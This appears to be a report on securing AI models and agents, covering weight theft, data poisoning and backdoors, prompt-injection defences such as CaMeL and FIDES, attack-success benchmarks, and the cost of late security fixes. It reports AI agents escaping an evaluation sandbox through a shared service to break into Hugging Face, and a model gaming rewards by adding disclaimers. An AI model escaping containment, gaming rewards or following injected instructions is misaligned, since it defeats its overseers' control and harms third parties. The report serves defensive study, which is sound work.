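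The experts disagreed about how many people should have access to model weights. Some thought the weights could not be secure unless a company cut the number to the low tens, while others considered this unnecessary or unworkable. Software that lets researchers run experiments without reading the weights would ease this disagreement, because far fewer people would need direct access.

Limits on outbound traffic protect large models better than small ones. At one megabyte a second, a thief would need about 23 days to copy a two-terabyte model, which gives the owner time to notice. The shop's model might be eight gigabytes, which would take only a little over two hours to copy. A busy public service also has to send out a lot of text, so its limit can't be very low. A training job doesn't need the internet once the base model and the tickets are in place, so the shop can block its access completely.

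None of this protects the knowledge of how to train a good model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) identifies 44 ways to steal such knowledge and notes that people can pass some of it on in a brief conversation.

### Hardware that attests to its software

Encryption protects weights in storage and on the network, but a processor normally has to decrypt them to use them. Confidential computing keeps the decrypted weights in a protected area of memory that the machine's operator isn't supposed to be able to read. It depends on attestation, which works like this:

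1. When the serving system starts, the hardware calculates a hash of the software it has loaded.
2. The hardware signs that hash with a key that the manufacturer built into it.
3. A separate key server checks the signature and compares the hash with a list of approved software.
4. If they match, the key server releases the key that decrypts the weights.

The key server is a policy decision point for machines, so even a server in the company's own data centre gets no weights if it is running altered software. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the right next step for protecting weights, although in mid-2024 RAND considered it not yet ready for production.

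Attestation shows which software started but doesn't show that it is safe, so an approved program with a flaw can still leak the weights. The owner also has to trust the manufacturer's design, keys and built-in software. Someone with physical access to a machine, or with a program running on the same processor, may be able to work out secrets from timing, power use or memory traffic. Attested hardware also doesn't prevent a poisoned model from running normally.

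### Querying, fine-tuning and replacing a running model

Many teams protect an endpoint with a single key that lets its holder query, fine-tune or replace the model. Querying shows the holder the model's answers, while fine-tuning can change those answers for everyone. Replacing the model can bypass all the earlier checks unless the serving system verifies the new one.

Fine-tuning needs the same protection as write access to a database. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, poisoning 90 of 4,500 refusal examples (2%) was enough to make the backdoor work more than 90% of the time. Souly and colleagues planted backdoors in GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. At the shop, only the training job should be able to fine-tune, and its output should go back through the registry as a new checkpoint. An engineer on night duty may need to switch to the previous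 approved model in an emergency, but does not need permission to upload a different one.

Anyone with permission to query a model can collect many of its answers and use them to train another model to imitate it. Storage controls don't prevent this, because the copier never touches the weights. From level 3, RAND recommends limiting the number of queries for each credential. If a copier needs a million answers and each account is limited to 10,000 a day, collecting them takes 100 days with one account but only one day with 100 accounts. A quota should therefore apply to a customer as a whole, and staff should search the logs for accounts that share payment details or send similar sets of questions.

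Such patterns are not proof, since a company testing a product may also send thousands of varied questions. The logs contain customers' messages, so the shop has to restrict who reads them.

How much someone trying to copy a model can learn also depends on what the endpoint returns. A chatbot returns whole paragraphs, while the shop's model can give only 16 different answers, because its form combines one of eight reasons with a yes or no. Customers never see the form.

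### Relying on a supplier

Most organisations don't train models from scratch. OpenSSF notes that the team that trains a large model is generally not the team that uses it. How much the team using the model can check depends on what it receives.

| What the team wants to know | It trains its own model | It fine-tunes a downloaded model | It rents a model through an endpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the training data sound? | It can inspect the data, within limits | It can inspect only the data it added | It relies on the supplier's statements |
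| Are these the right weights? | It checks its own signature | It checks the publisher's signature, if there is one | It normally sees only a version name |
| Who can copy the weights? | It sets the permissions | Anyone can copy the base model, but it controls its own version | It relies on the supplier's controls |
| Who can read the queries? | It controls the logs | It controls the logs | It relies on the contract |

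NSA and its partners advise buyers to get assurances from a model's developer about its data and sources, and to strongly consider requiring formal certification that the model is free from known compromised data. This certification is weak because it covers only known compromises, so a supplier that never checked for compromised data could honestly sign it. A buyer learns more by asking how the supplier filters its data and what happened when it tested the filter. The agencies say suppliers should ideally be able to show this.

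A contract can also require the supplier to keep a model version available for a fixed period, give notice before changing it, report any theft or poisoning quickly, and let an outside auditor inspect its controls. If the supplier breaks these terms, the shop may get compensation, but only after the harm is done. A small shop probably can't negotiate such terms with a large AI company and will have to choose between suppliers based on the evidence they publish.

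Renting isn't necessarily less secure, because a large supplier can afford guards, specialists and attested hardware that the shop can't, though the shop can't confirm that they work. The shop can test the rented model with its own tickets, but those tests are unlikely to include the trigger for a backdoor that somebody planted before the supplier trained the model. The shop's main protection against such a backdoor is the two-field form.

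## Can access control contain an agent that has been misled?

The two-field form protects the shop because a misled model can do very little with it. Most companies want more from an agent than a completed form. So suppose the shop had built its single-agent design after all, with every check on identity and permission in place, and Priya asks the agent to answer ticket 9034:

1. The agent reads the ticket, which it may do because Priya gave it the ticket.
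2. It looks up an order, which it may do because support work requires orders.
3. It emails the customer, which it may do because answering customers is its job.

Suppose that text in the ticket leads the agent to look up somebody else's order in step 2 and include the details in step 3. The agent's credential is genuine, the model is the approved version, Priya did delegate the task, and the agent has permission for all three types of action. A stranger still receives another customer's address, and the log records the reply as routine.

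A token limited to order 7716 would have prevented this. But to issue one, somebody has to know which order the ticket concerns before the agent reads it. Some tasks also need many records. If Priya wants a summary of the month's delivery complaints, the agent has to read all of them.

### The confused deputy

The NCSC calls an agent in this position a confused deputy, a term that also fits ordinary programs. Suppose a reporting program can write to any folder on a server and lets each user choose where to save a report. A user who isn't allowed to change the payroll file names that file as the destination, and the program overwrites it. The server allows this because the program has permission to write to the file, and nothing checks whether the user does.

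The usual remedy is to check each operation against the authority of the person who asked for it. Delegation tokens do this for agents, so a customer who asks the shop's agent for somebody else's order gets nothing.

This remedy fails on ticket 9034 because the agent acts with the authority of Priya, who may read every order, while the misleading text comes from a customer. Once the customer's words are in the prompt, nothing reliably separates them from Priya's, so the decision point receives a valid request from Priya's agent. Token exchange therefore protects the shop when a customer misuses an agent, but not when an employee's agent reads misleading text from a customer.

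A designer can close this gap by keeping strangers' text away from the component that chooses the agent's actions, or by recording who wrote each piece of data and restricting its use accordingly. Either way, the designer has to assume that somebody will eventually mislead the model.

### Treating the model as untrusted

An operating system treats every program it runs as potentially hostile and checks the program's requests. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should treat the model inside an agent the same way. Security then depends on trusted parts outside the model, such as the sandbox, the policy and the software that applies the policy to every action, and requires no assumption about how well the model resists manipulation.

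As evidence, they analyse eleven attacks on products such as Microsoft Copilot, ChatGPT and Claude Code, and identify which of five established security principles each product violated.

| Principle | In plain words | Attacks that involved a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Secure information flow | Sensitive data doesn't reach places that shouldn't have it | 11 |
| Least privilege | The agent has only the access its task needs | 6 |
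| Complete mediation | Every request goes through the check, and there is no way around it | 3 |
| Tamper resistance | The agent can't change the parts that restrict it | 2 |
| Allowance for human error | The design still works when people misread a prompt or set a rule wrongly | 2 |

Christodorescu and colleagues write that the principles could have mitigated the attacks "in many cases", but don't say how many. All eleven attacks involved a failure of information flow, so the information-flow principle alone might in theory have blocked them all. But nobody rebuilt the products and repeated the attacks, and for several of the attacks the paper describes a dependable defence as an open problem. The sample is also narrow, because ten of the attacks come from the work of one co-author, Rehberger, who writes Embrace The Red. They show what a skilled researcher can do to well-known products,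 but not which attacks companies suffer most often.

Some of the remedies are cheap. Amp, a programming agent, could edit the settings file that listed which commands it could run without approval, and making that file read-only for the agent would have prevented this. Others run into difficulties that the paper discusses at length:

- **Policies have to fit the task.** The developer of a phone app can list its permissions in advance because the app does a fixed job. An agent gets its job from a sentence somebody typed a minute ago, and the job may change along the way.
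- **A model is a poor author of policies.** A language model can turn that sentence into a policy, but nobody can prove that the policy is right. If a model also enforces it, an attacker can try to mislead that model too.
- **Rules and actions are at different levels.** "Don't share sensitive data" is easy for a person to understand, but the software sees file names and network requests, and no formal language defines "sensitive".
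- **Labels spread.** When a model combines data from several sources, the only safe assumption is that its answer depends on all of them. Before long every piece of data carries every label, and the labels are useless.

The shop largely avoids the first two difficulties because handling refunds is the same job every day and the head of finance can check nine rules. A general office assistant lacks these advantages, so the approach is much further from working there.

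### Keeping three things apart

The simplest design rule is to avoid giving one agent all three abilities in what Simon Willison, a developer who has written about prompt injection since 2022, calls the "lethal trifecta". Agentic Mesh's *Anthropic's Zero Trust Agents* quotes them as access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. An agent with all three can leak data to whoever wrote the untrusted content. Following the rule needs no new software.

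Meta's Agents Rule of Two is a related proposal that Willison (2025) covered that November in *Prompt injection*. It broadens the third ability to changing something or communicating externally. An agent may have any two of the three abilities in one session, but needs human supervision if it has all three.

The shop's single-agent design has all three. The agent needs access to orders to tell customers where their parcels are, and it needs customers' messages to have anything to answer. Removing its access to email turns it into the drafting design, in which staff send every reply. Even then, the shop has to stop the draft from loading pictures or links from outside servers, because a web address can also carry data out.

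Two abilities can still cause harm. An agent that reads tickets and pays refunds satisfies Meta's rule if it can't see private data, yet a misleading ticket could cost the shop money. A team also has to count the abilities of connected agents together. If an agent that reads strangers' messages saves notes for another that can read orders and send email, the pair has all three abilities.

Most designs of this type give up some usefulness for safety. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describes work by eleven researchers from organisations including IBM, Google and Microsoft, who recommend preventing an agent from solving arbitrary tasks.

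### Separating planning from reading

A company that needs all three abilities can divide them between two models. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes a privileged model and a quarantined model. The privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools, but it never reads text from strangers. The quarantined model reads that text but has no tools. Software stores the quarantined model's answer under a name such as "summary 1", so the privileged model can choose where to send it without reading it.

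Researchers at Google DeepMind pointed out a gap in this design and addressed it in 2025 with a system called CaMeL. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send Bob a document and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The quarantined model has to find the address, so a malicious line in the notes could make it return a different one. The agent would then follow the original plan but send the document to the wrong person.

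In CaMeL, the privileged model writes its plan as a short program. Ordinary software runs the program, records which values came from which sources, and checks a policy before each tool call. The software has a record that the address came from the notes, so it can prompt the user for confirmation before sending anything to an unfamiliar address.

At the shop, Priya might ask a CaMeL-style agent to tell the customer on ticket 9034 where their parcel is. The privileged model sees only her request and a description of the tools, and writes this plan:

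1. Fetch ticket 9034.
2. Have the quarantined model find the order number in the ticket.
3. Look up that order.
4. Have the quarantined model write a sentence saying where the parcel is.
5. Email the sentence to the address on the account that opened the ticket.

The shop's policy is that an email may contain only information its recipient is allowed to read. When the software combines two pieces of data, only people who may read both may read the result. An honest ticket and a misleading one then produce different labels:

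| Value | Who may read it if the ticket is honest | Who may read it if the ticket is misleading |
|---|---|---|
| The ticket | This customer and staff | This customer and staff |
| The order number | This customer and staff (7716) | This customer and staff (2208) |
| The order record | This customer and staff | A different customer and staff |
| The sentence about the parcel | This customer and staff | Staff only |
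| The email to this customer | Sent | Stopped |

In the last column, the ticket completely misleads the quarantined model, but the other customer's data doesn't leave the shop. The ticket can't add a step to the plan either, because the privileged model wrote the plan before the ticket was opened.

The policy doesn't check whether the sentence is true. A misleading ticket could still make the quarantined model write that the parcel had arrived, or pick a different order belonging to the same customer. The plan also has to be complete in advance, so the design can't handle a request to do whatever the ticket asks. CaMeL's designers acknowledge that somebody has to write and maintain the policies, and that users who get too many questions may approve everything.

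FIDES, a Microsoft system described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), is more flexible. It lets the planning model keep choosing steps as results come in. The software labels each result with who may read it and whether outsiders could have influenced it. If a result is less trusted than the conversation so far, the software replaces it with a name, so the model can pass the result on without seeing it. The agent may take an important action only if untrusted text did not influence the choice, and it may send data only to people allowed to read it.

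Some tasks need an exception because the agent has to know what a message says before it can choose the next step. For these tasks, Costa and colleagues let a quarantined model answer a narrow question, such as whether an email asks for a meeting. A yes or no answer carries one bit of information, which is too little to contain an injected instruction, so a policy can allow it to influence the plan. The shop's form works the same way, since its 16 possible answers carry four bits.

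### Attacks stopped and tasks completed

Researchers often test these designs on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates office work, travel booking, banking and the messaging service Slack. It has 97 ordinary tasks, plus about 35 goals that an attacker tries to achieve by planting text in the data. A defence should stop the attacks while still letting the agent complete the ordinary tasks.

Costa and colleagues compared FIDES with an ordinary agent, both running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. They corrected the benchmark's count of successful attacks by hand, because it included some that had done no real harm. The task figures below are from runs without attacks.

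| Design | Successful attacks | Office tasks completed | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policy | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with policy checks | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with policy checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The policy checks stopped every attack with either design, but FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks on average than an ordinary agent under the same checks, and 16 points more with OpenAI's o1, which is better at reasoning. However, an unprotected agent with GPT-4o completed about 84% of the tasks, while FIDES completed about 50%. A company that replaced an unprotected agent with FIDES would therefore lose about 34 points.

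Much of that loss is intentional. In many banking tasks, the agent must read a file and follow its instructions, which is what an attacker wants it to do. About 44% of the banking tasks require the agent to choose its next step based on what it has read, compared with 5% of the office tasks. Before buying such a defence, a team can estimate the loss by sorting its own tasks in the same way.

The perfect security score deserves some caution because the labels covered every attack in advance. Costa and colleagues labelled a field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it. A company has to work out for itself which fields a stranger can write in, and could easily miss the delivery note.

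CaMeL stopped nearly all the AgentDojo attacks and completed a comparable share of tasks, according to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025). *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), co-authored by one of CaMeL's designers, tested whether this protection holds when several agents cooperate. The study divided AgentDojo's tools among specialised agents under a coordinator and ran 949 attack cases on each of five models.

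On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL and 0.2% when each agent used it separately. The remaining attacks succeeded because one protected agent passed a stranger's text to another as part of an instruction. Peters-Gill and colleagues then made the agents send instructions and data through separate channels, and no attack succeeded. They used no policies about who may read what, so these results measure only the effect of separating planning from reading.

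The 12.9% average covers models with very different results. Attacks on an unprotected GPT-4.1 succeeded 36.1% of the time, while none succeeded against the newer GPT-5.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this zero may reflect which attacks the benchmark contains, and doesn't show that the model would resist stronger attacks that adapt to its defences. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite succeeded 2.1% of the time, but the model completed only 28% of ordinary tasks, so it may have been too weak to carry out the attackers' instructions either.

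On another benchmark, which covers the management of industrial equipment, CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. The separate channels reduced it by another 3.2 points on average and by less than one point for the strongest models. Stronger models therefore seem to lose less performance to the protection, though the loss is still noticeable.

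### Training and filters

AI companies also train models to ignore planted instructions, and add filters that examine what a model reads and does. In Anthropic's published tests of its browser agent, the company's own automated attacker succeeded in 13.8% of attempts against Claude Sonnet 4 and 8.0% against the later Claude Opus 4.5, both without filters. Improved filters reduced the figure for Opus 4.5 to 1.4%, so in this test the filters helped more than the newer model did.

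*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on an outside contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to mislead 13 models. An attempt usually counted as a success only if the agent did something harmful and its final answer gave the user no sign of it. Attempts succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

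The contest was not fully independent, because staff from several companies whose models were in it took part alongside British and American government institutes. Participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, advantages real attackers seldom have, but they had only one turn to succeed. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe the results as an upper limit for single-turn attacks, not an estimate of how often attacks succeed in practice. New attacks soon make such figures outdated, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds of the contest up to August 2026.

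The system cards Anthropic publishes with its models show how much the result depends on the setting. VentureBeat reported the figures for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, and later those for Opus 4.8.

| Model and setting | Attempts allowed | Success without safeguards | Success with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, restricted coding environment | 200 | 0% | Not needed |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 200 | 78.6% | 57.1% |
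| Opus 4.8, coding environment | 1 | 7.03% | 2.09% |

The coding tests differed between the two models, so their results don't show that Opus 4.8 is worse. The results for the graphical interface are more useful. Without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. If every attempt had the same independent chance, an attacker would be more than 99% likely to succeed within 25 tries. The actual figure after 200 tries was 78.6%, which suggests that attacks succeed quickly in some scenarios but fail in others after almost any number of attempts. A team should therefore test its own agent in its own setting, with repeated attempts, instead of relying on an average.

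More recent results are much better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that, according to Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5, attacks succeeded in none of 129 browser scenarios. In a more general test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, compared with 5.5% against Opus 4.8. Zero successful attacks in 129 scenarios is still consistent with a true success rate of about 2.3%, and the browser result comes from the model's developer.

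Willison argues that 99% is a failing grade in security, because an attacker will look for the remaining 1%. Whether that is too strict depends on how much damage a successful attack can do. Suppose somebody sends 200 malicious tickets and 1% of them work, so about two succeed. With the single-agent design, each could expose many customers' orders. With the split design, the two together can cost the shop at most a couple of small refunds. Training and filters are worth having with either design, but the shop could reasonably accept the remaining failures only with the split one.

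### Access and intent

Some critics object that zero trust controls what an agent can reach, when the real danger is what the agent is trying to do. In Help Net Security's *Zero trust AI agents demand a different kind of security*, Chris Webber of Teleport, which sells access controls for agents, says that individually authorised actions can be destructive together. He adds that an agent may drift from its objective without any attack. In a passage that Agentic Mesh quotes, Anthropic similarly concedes that traditional access controls "won't prevent agents from misusing legitimate permissions".

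Agentic Mesh proposes that an outside authority approve each action for one task, with limits on data and time. The shop's refund gateway already does much of this. This kind of approval addresses the part of the objection about broad, standing permissions, but it doesn't reveal intent. The gateway can check that a refund is £18 for an item the customer bought, but not whether the model requested it to help the customer or because of an instruction hidden in the message.

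The best reply is that access limits work even when nobody knows the intent behind an action. Christodorescu and colleagues want systems to block a prohibited action whether an attacker, an error or the model's own aims caused it. They also note that people can read a policy, check it against a specification and tighten it without allowing anything it used to forbid. Retraining a model doesn't guarantee this, since a new version may resist one attack better and another worse.

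This reply depends on the limits holding. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got around the restrictions on an internal evaluation by using a shared software service, and some security experts expect capable models to keep finding such gaps. Christodorescu and colleagues respond that the principles were sound but the implementation was incomplete, because the checks did not cover every route. That seems right, but the same could be said after any escape, and covering every route becomes harder as a system grows. An agent with few connections is therefore easier to contain than one with many, however good the policy is.

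The objection is correct about what access control can't detect, but that is a reason to add monitoring while keeping the limits. A monitor can misjudge intent, and the limits then determine how much harm the mistake can do.

### Harms that access control leaves

Access limits do little when the harm is a bad decision that the agent is permitted to make. In one of the contest's scenarios, an email assistant marks a message about a contract deadline as read and leaves it out of its summary. Any useful email assistant needs permission to do both, and no access rule would distinguish this message from a newsletter.

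Such mistakes also happen without an attacker. Peters-Gill and colleagues saw agents return data for different dates when they could not find data for the dates they needed. The coordinating agent sometimes used this data without detecting the mismatch, because it had settled its plan before the data came back.

Small permitted actions can also add up. A thief with 300 accounts could take £30,000 from the shop in 30 days without breaking the daily or per-customer limit, though someone checking monthly totals would have a good chance of noticing. The shop needs limits and reports that cover longer periods, because checking each refund separately can't reveal the pattern.

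Data can leak in the same gradual way. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that someone who can see which tools an agent calls may infer a little about the data it has read. If each run reveals the answer to one yes-or-no question, 34 runs are enough to reveal a ten-digit phone number. Limiting how often one person can prompt the agent to consult the same record would slow the leak.

Finally, somebody has to find the wrong decisions that the rules allowed, and the agent's own summary may not mention them. The shop's auditor could compare ten random refunds a week with the customers' messages. If 2% of refunds rest on a misreading, one week's sample has only about an 18% chance of including one, but 13 weeks of samples have about a 93% chance. Three months is soon enough to discover a mistaken £18 refund but far too late for an email that contains a customer's address, so the shop should apply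 its strictest controls to the actions it can't reverse.

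## Does early security work reduce later rework?

The shop chose its split design while the single agent was still a drawing, so the change took little work. If it had found the same threats after launch, its engineers would have had to rewrite the tools, permissions and logs. This is called rework, which means changing something already built because a requirement or flaw was found late. Avoiding rework is one of the main reasons people give for threat modelling early, and they often cite a figure for how much more a late fix costs.

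### Where the figures come from

Synopsys, which sold security-testing tools at the time, says the cost of a fix rises exponentially during development and cites a sixfold difference reported by IBM's Systems Sciences Institute. Computer Things, a newsletter by the programmer Hillel Wayne, describes many articles that cite the same institute for a hundredfold difference.

Wayne says the IBM study doesn't exist, citing an exhaustive search by Laurent Bossavit, who wrote a book about unsupported beliefs in software engineering. *Rubric*, an online note on the origin of the figures, concludes that the institute was a corporate training programme, not a research body. If the figures are based on any project data, that data is from 1981 at the latest and possibly from 1967.

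The other main source is Barry Boehm's 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics*, which does rest on real projects. *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) traced nearly every citation it found back to this book or Boehm's related work. Boehm's curve of the cost of fixes combines 1970s data on large systems from IBM, the telephone companies GTE and Bell Labs, and the defence contractor TRW. On large projects, the cost of a fix rose about a hundredfold before the software reached its users. Boehm also published a much flatter curve for small projects, which people quote less often.

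According to TechWell's *What Does It Really Cost to Fix a Software Defect?* (2013), Bossavit also disputes this evidence, arguing that Boehm misrepresented the few studies he cited and that one of them found a two-to-one difference in the opposite direction. Menzies and colleagues add that nobody published the underlying data points and that it is unclear whether some of the studies measured hours or money.

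Later authors made the evidence look stronger than it was. A 2004 NASA report listed nine sources as studies of what errors cost. Menzies and colleagues checked them and found real project data behind only one, Boehm's book. Four of the other entries were invented examples, and the one with the steepest cost increase, from 1 to 1,000, gave no data.

The claim could still be true despite its poor sourcing. Engineers from Toshiba and IBM reported at workshops that fixes on large projects cost 137 and 117 times as much after delivery as early on, though they didn't share their data. But NASA's Johnson Space Center found that certain non-critical defects took 1.2 hours to fix early and 1.5 hours late. On a million-line missile defence system, design changes took about twice the effort of changes to the code or tests. The difference evidently depends on the project and the kind of flaw, so a universal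 multiplier isn't a sound basis for a budget request.

### A test on 171 projects

Menzies and colleagues looked for the effect in 171 commercial projects from 2006 to 2014, including banking systems, web portals and medical devices. The typical project had six people and lasted about two months. All the teams used the Team Software Process, a method in which developers log their time by the minute, review their own work and then have colleagues inspect it. Two of the researchers worked for the institute that developed the method.

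For each defect, the developers recorded the phase in which somebody introduced it and the phase in which somebody removed it. The researchers estimated the cost of a fix by taking all the time spent on a review or test, including the repairs, and dividing it by the number of defects it dealt with. They then compared defects from the same phase that teams had removed at different times. These are the median results in minutes:

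| Where the defect began | First review of that work | Integration test | System test | Acceptance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 13 | 33 | 24 | Too few cases |
| Design | 11 | 17 | 13 | 14 |
| Code | 10 | 14 | 13 | 16 |

None of the increases in this table was statistically significant, because repair times varied so much within each group. The only significant increase, which is not in the table, was for mistakes made in planning. Their repair time rose from 8 minutes at the requirements review to 24 minutes during unit testing. Even among the slowest tenth of repairs, no increase came close to a hundredfold.

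The study therefore covers mistakes in requirements and design as well as coding defects. It doesn't examine security flaws separately, and about a quarter of the fixes were simple changes to documentation. It also stops at delivery, so it leaves out repairs to systems that customers already use. Menzies and colleagues reply that earlier studies reported huge increases before delivery too. That is a fair answer to those studies, but data on repairs after delivery is still missing.

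Two features of the study could hide the flaws that matter most to a threat modeller. The study divided the time for each test session evenly among the defects dealt with, so if one of ten defects took most of the day, it would look no slower to fix than the other nine. The teams also removed 44% of their defects before coding began, so the results may show that disciplined early work keeps late fixes quick. A team without that discipline can't assume that its own late fixes will take a quarter of an hour.

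Menzies and colleagues also allow that the old rule may still hold for a system's basic architecture. A mistake in the design of an aircraft carrier may be too expensive to correct, while engineers can revise the software for its radar displays many times. Threat modelling largely concerns architectural decisions, such as which component holds the payment credentials and whose text reaches the prompt. The study is good evidence against a universal multiplier, but it provides little evidence about these decisions.

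### What makes an AI system expensive to change

Some choices in the shop's design would be hard to reverse even with the best modern programming tools. Suppose the shop has fine-tuned its model on 20,000 tickets, and a customer then asks the shop to delete their messages. The shop can easily delete them from the archive, but the dependable way to remove them from the weights is to retrain the model without them.

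Retraining a small model might take a few hours of computing, but the work that follows is greater. Correcting a line of ordinary code usually affects only the parts of the program that depend on it, so engineers know where to look for side effects. But retraining can change any of the model's answers, so the shop has to repeat all its tests on the new version and have somebody approve the release.

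Machine unlearning is an attempt to avoid this by adjusting the finished weights until the model behaves as though it had never seen a record. The shop would still have to test whether the information had gone, and a customer's address that doesn't appear in 1,000 test answers might appear in the next one. Alternatively, the shop could divide its tickets into 20 groups, train a separate model on each and combine their answers, so that a deletion means retraining only one model. But each model would learn from only 1,000 tickets, which may make it less accurate, and the shop would have to choose this arrangement before training anything.

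Companies rarely publish how much time or money they spend redoing training. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives two measurements, both in time. The first concerns reinforcement learning, in which developers train a model by rewarding good results on practice tasks. In February 2026, Anthropic's staff saw signs that its Mythos Preview model was finding ways to earn rewards without doing the tasks properly. For example, it kept adding disclaimers to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty. The staff went back to a checkpoint from before the model had learned this and changed the tasks, losing three days of training.

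The loss was only three days because somebody noticed quickly and a suitable checkpoint existed. Anthropic didn't detect similar behaviour in an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, until late in training. A company generally has to repeat whatever training it did between the last sound checkpoint and the discovery of the problem. Frequent checkpoints and early monitoring can therefore reduce the rework a mistake causes, even if nobody foresees it.

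The second measurement is a pause of about a month at Anthropic. By spring 2026, the company was producing new training tasks faster than it could check them, and some runs had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning, which could teach a model to hide what it is thinking. In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to the tasks and rewards used in its main training runs while engineers rebuilt the software behind them. They flagged more than 10% of the training environments for problems and required every repaired one to pass a new review. Anthropic partly blames accumulated messy code, so this looks like ordinary software rework, except that each repair also needs a new check of what the model might learn.

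The two figures show that correcting a training problem can take from days to weeks, compared with minutes in the study of 171 projects. Neither figure is for removing a customer's data, and Anthropic doesn't report the money or staff hours spent in either case.

Permissions cause a different kind of rework. The shop has to change every tool that relies on a shared account, and it may also have to change how its staff work, because they may have come to rely on access they were never meant to have. The delay grows with the number of tools that depend on the account, even if the original mistake was simple.

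### When does the exercise pay for itself?

A team can compare the cost of threat modelling with the rework it might prevent:

**Expected saving = sum of p × d × (L − E) − M**

For each possible flaw, *p* is the chance that the design contains it and *d* is the chance that the exercise finds it. *L* and *E* are the costs of repairing it late and early. The team adds up the results for all the flaws and subtracts *M*, the cost of the exercise, once.

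The numbers in this example are invented for illustration. Suppose a project has a 30% chance of containing a particular flaw, and the threat modelling exercise has a 50% chance of finding it if it exists. The exercise takes 60 hours, and an early repair takes 20.

| Cost of a late repair | Expected repair time avoided | Result after the 60-hour exercise |
|---|---|---|
| 60 hours | 6 hours | Loses 54 hours |
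| 220 hours | 30 hours | Loses 30 hours |
| 420 hours | 60 hours | Breaks even |
| 620 hours | 90 hours | Saves 30 hours |

The first row uses a threefold increase, the largest that Menzies and colleagues could confirm. At that rate, a 60-hour exercise to find one flaw takes more time than it saves. It breaks even only if a late repair takes E + M/(p × d) = 20 + 60/0.15 = 420 hours, which is 21 times as long as an early one.

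Most designs have more than one possible flaw, which considerably strengthens the case for threat modelling. Ten flaws with the same probabilities, each taking 40 fewer hours to repair if found early, would together save 60 hours on average, enough to make up for the time the exercise takes. Preventing several moderate problems can therefore justify threat modelling, even if none of them would have been a disaster.

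The formula also shows where to spend the time. At the same odds, it is worth spending up to 18 minutes checking an email template that would take two extra hours to change later (0.15 × 2 hours), and up to 90 hours checking what goes into a training set if a mistake would add 600 hours of retraining, testing and work with customers.

The result is sensitive to numbers that nobody knows well. The student teams that used STRIDE found 36% of the threats on the reference list. If *d* is 0.36 instead of 0.5, the break-even point rises from 420 hours to about 576. *d* should also include only flaws that the team would otherwise have missed at that stage, so the shared account should be left out if an engineer would have questioned it in an ordinary design review.

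*L* is harder to estimate because it covers several outcomes. Some flaws stay in a system for years without consequence, while others lead to an incident, an investigation and payments to customers. Suppose an undiscovered flaw has a 10% chance of causing an incident that takes 5,000 hours to resolve, and otherwise takes 100 hours to repair. The expected value of *L* is 590 hours (0.1 × 5,000 + 0.9 × 100), 500 of which come from the unlikely incident. A team that counted only the typical repair time would conclude that the exercise wasn't worthwhile.

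Calculating with low, middle and high values of *L* is therefore better than arguing about a single estimate. If the exercise produces a net saving only at the high value, it is in effect insurance. That can be sensible, but the budget request should not describe it as a way to finish sooner.

### Late security work at OpenAI and Anthropic

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking abilities broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test environment had no direct internet connection, but the agents could fetch software packages from an internal service shared with other workloads, and they exploited that service to get out. The failed assumption was that blocking direct internet access would isolate the agents even if they could still reach shared services.

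OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes several earlier signs that the assumption was wrong:

- On 26 May, agents reached the internet through the shared service, and around that time an internal team saw instances of forbidden access.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about the agents' activity. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation.
- On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that somebody or something had taken administrator-level control of the service. OpenAI repaired the weakness it had found, tightened access and resumed the evaluations two days later.
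- On 8 July, agents reached the internet again. They went on to exploit a different flaw in the same service, and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

OpenAI had corrected one flaw but kept the assumption behind the design. When responders found the first escape route, a revised threat model might have led them to ask what else the agents could reach through the service. Dealing with that question would have taken less work on 5 July than on 20 July, when OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in.

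OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that, as part of the repairs, the company stopped its most advanced models from running in research systems wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. Engineers then examined each workload separately to decide whether it could resume. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks. New monitoring continues to use roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors. The company describes "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no total.

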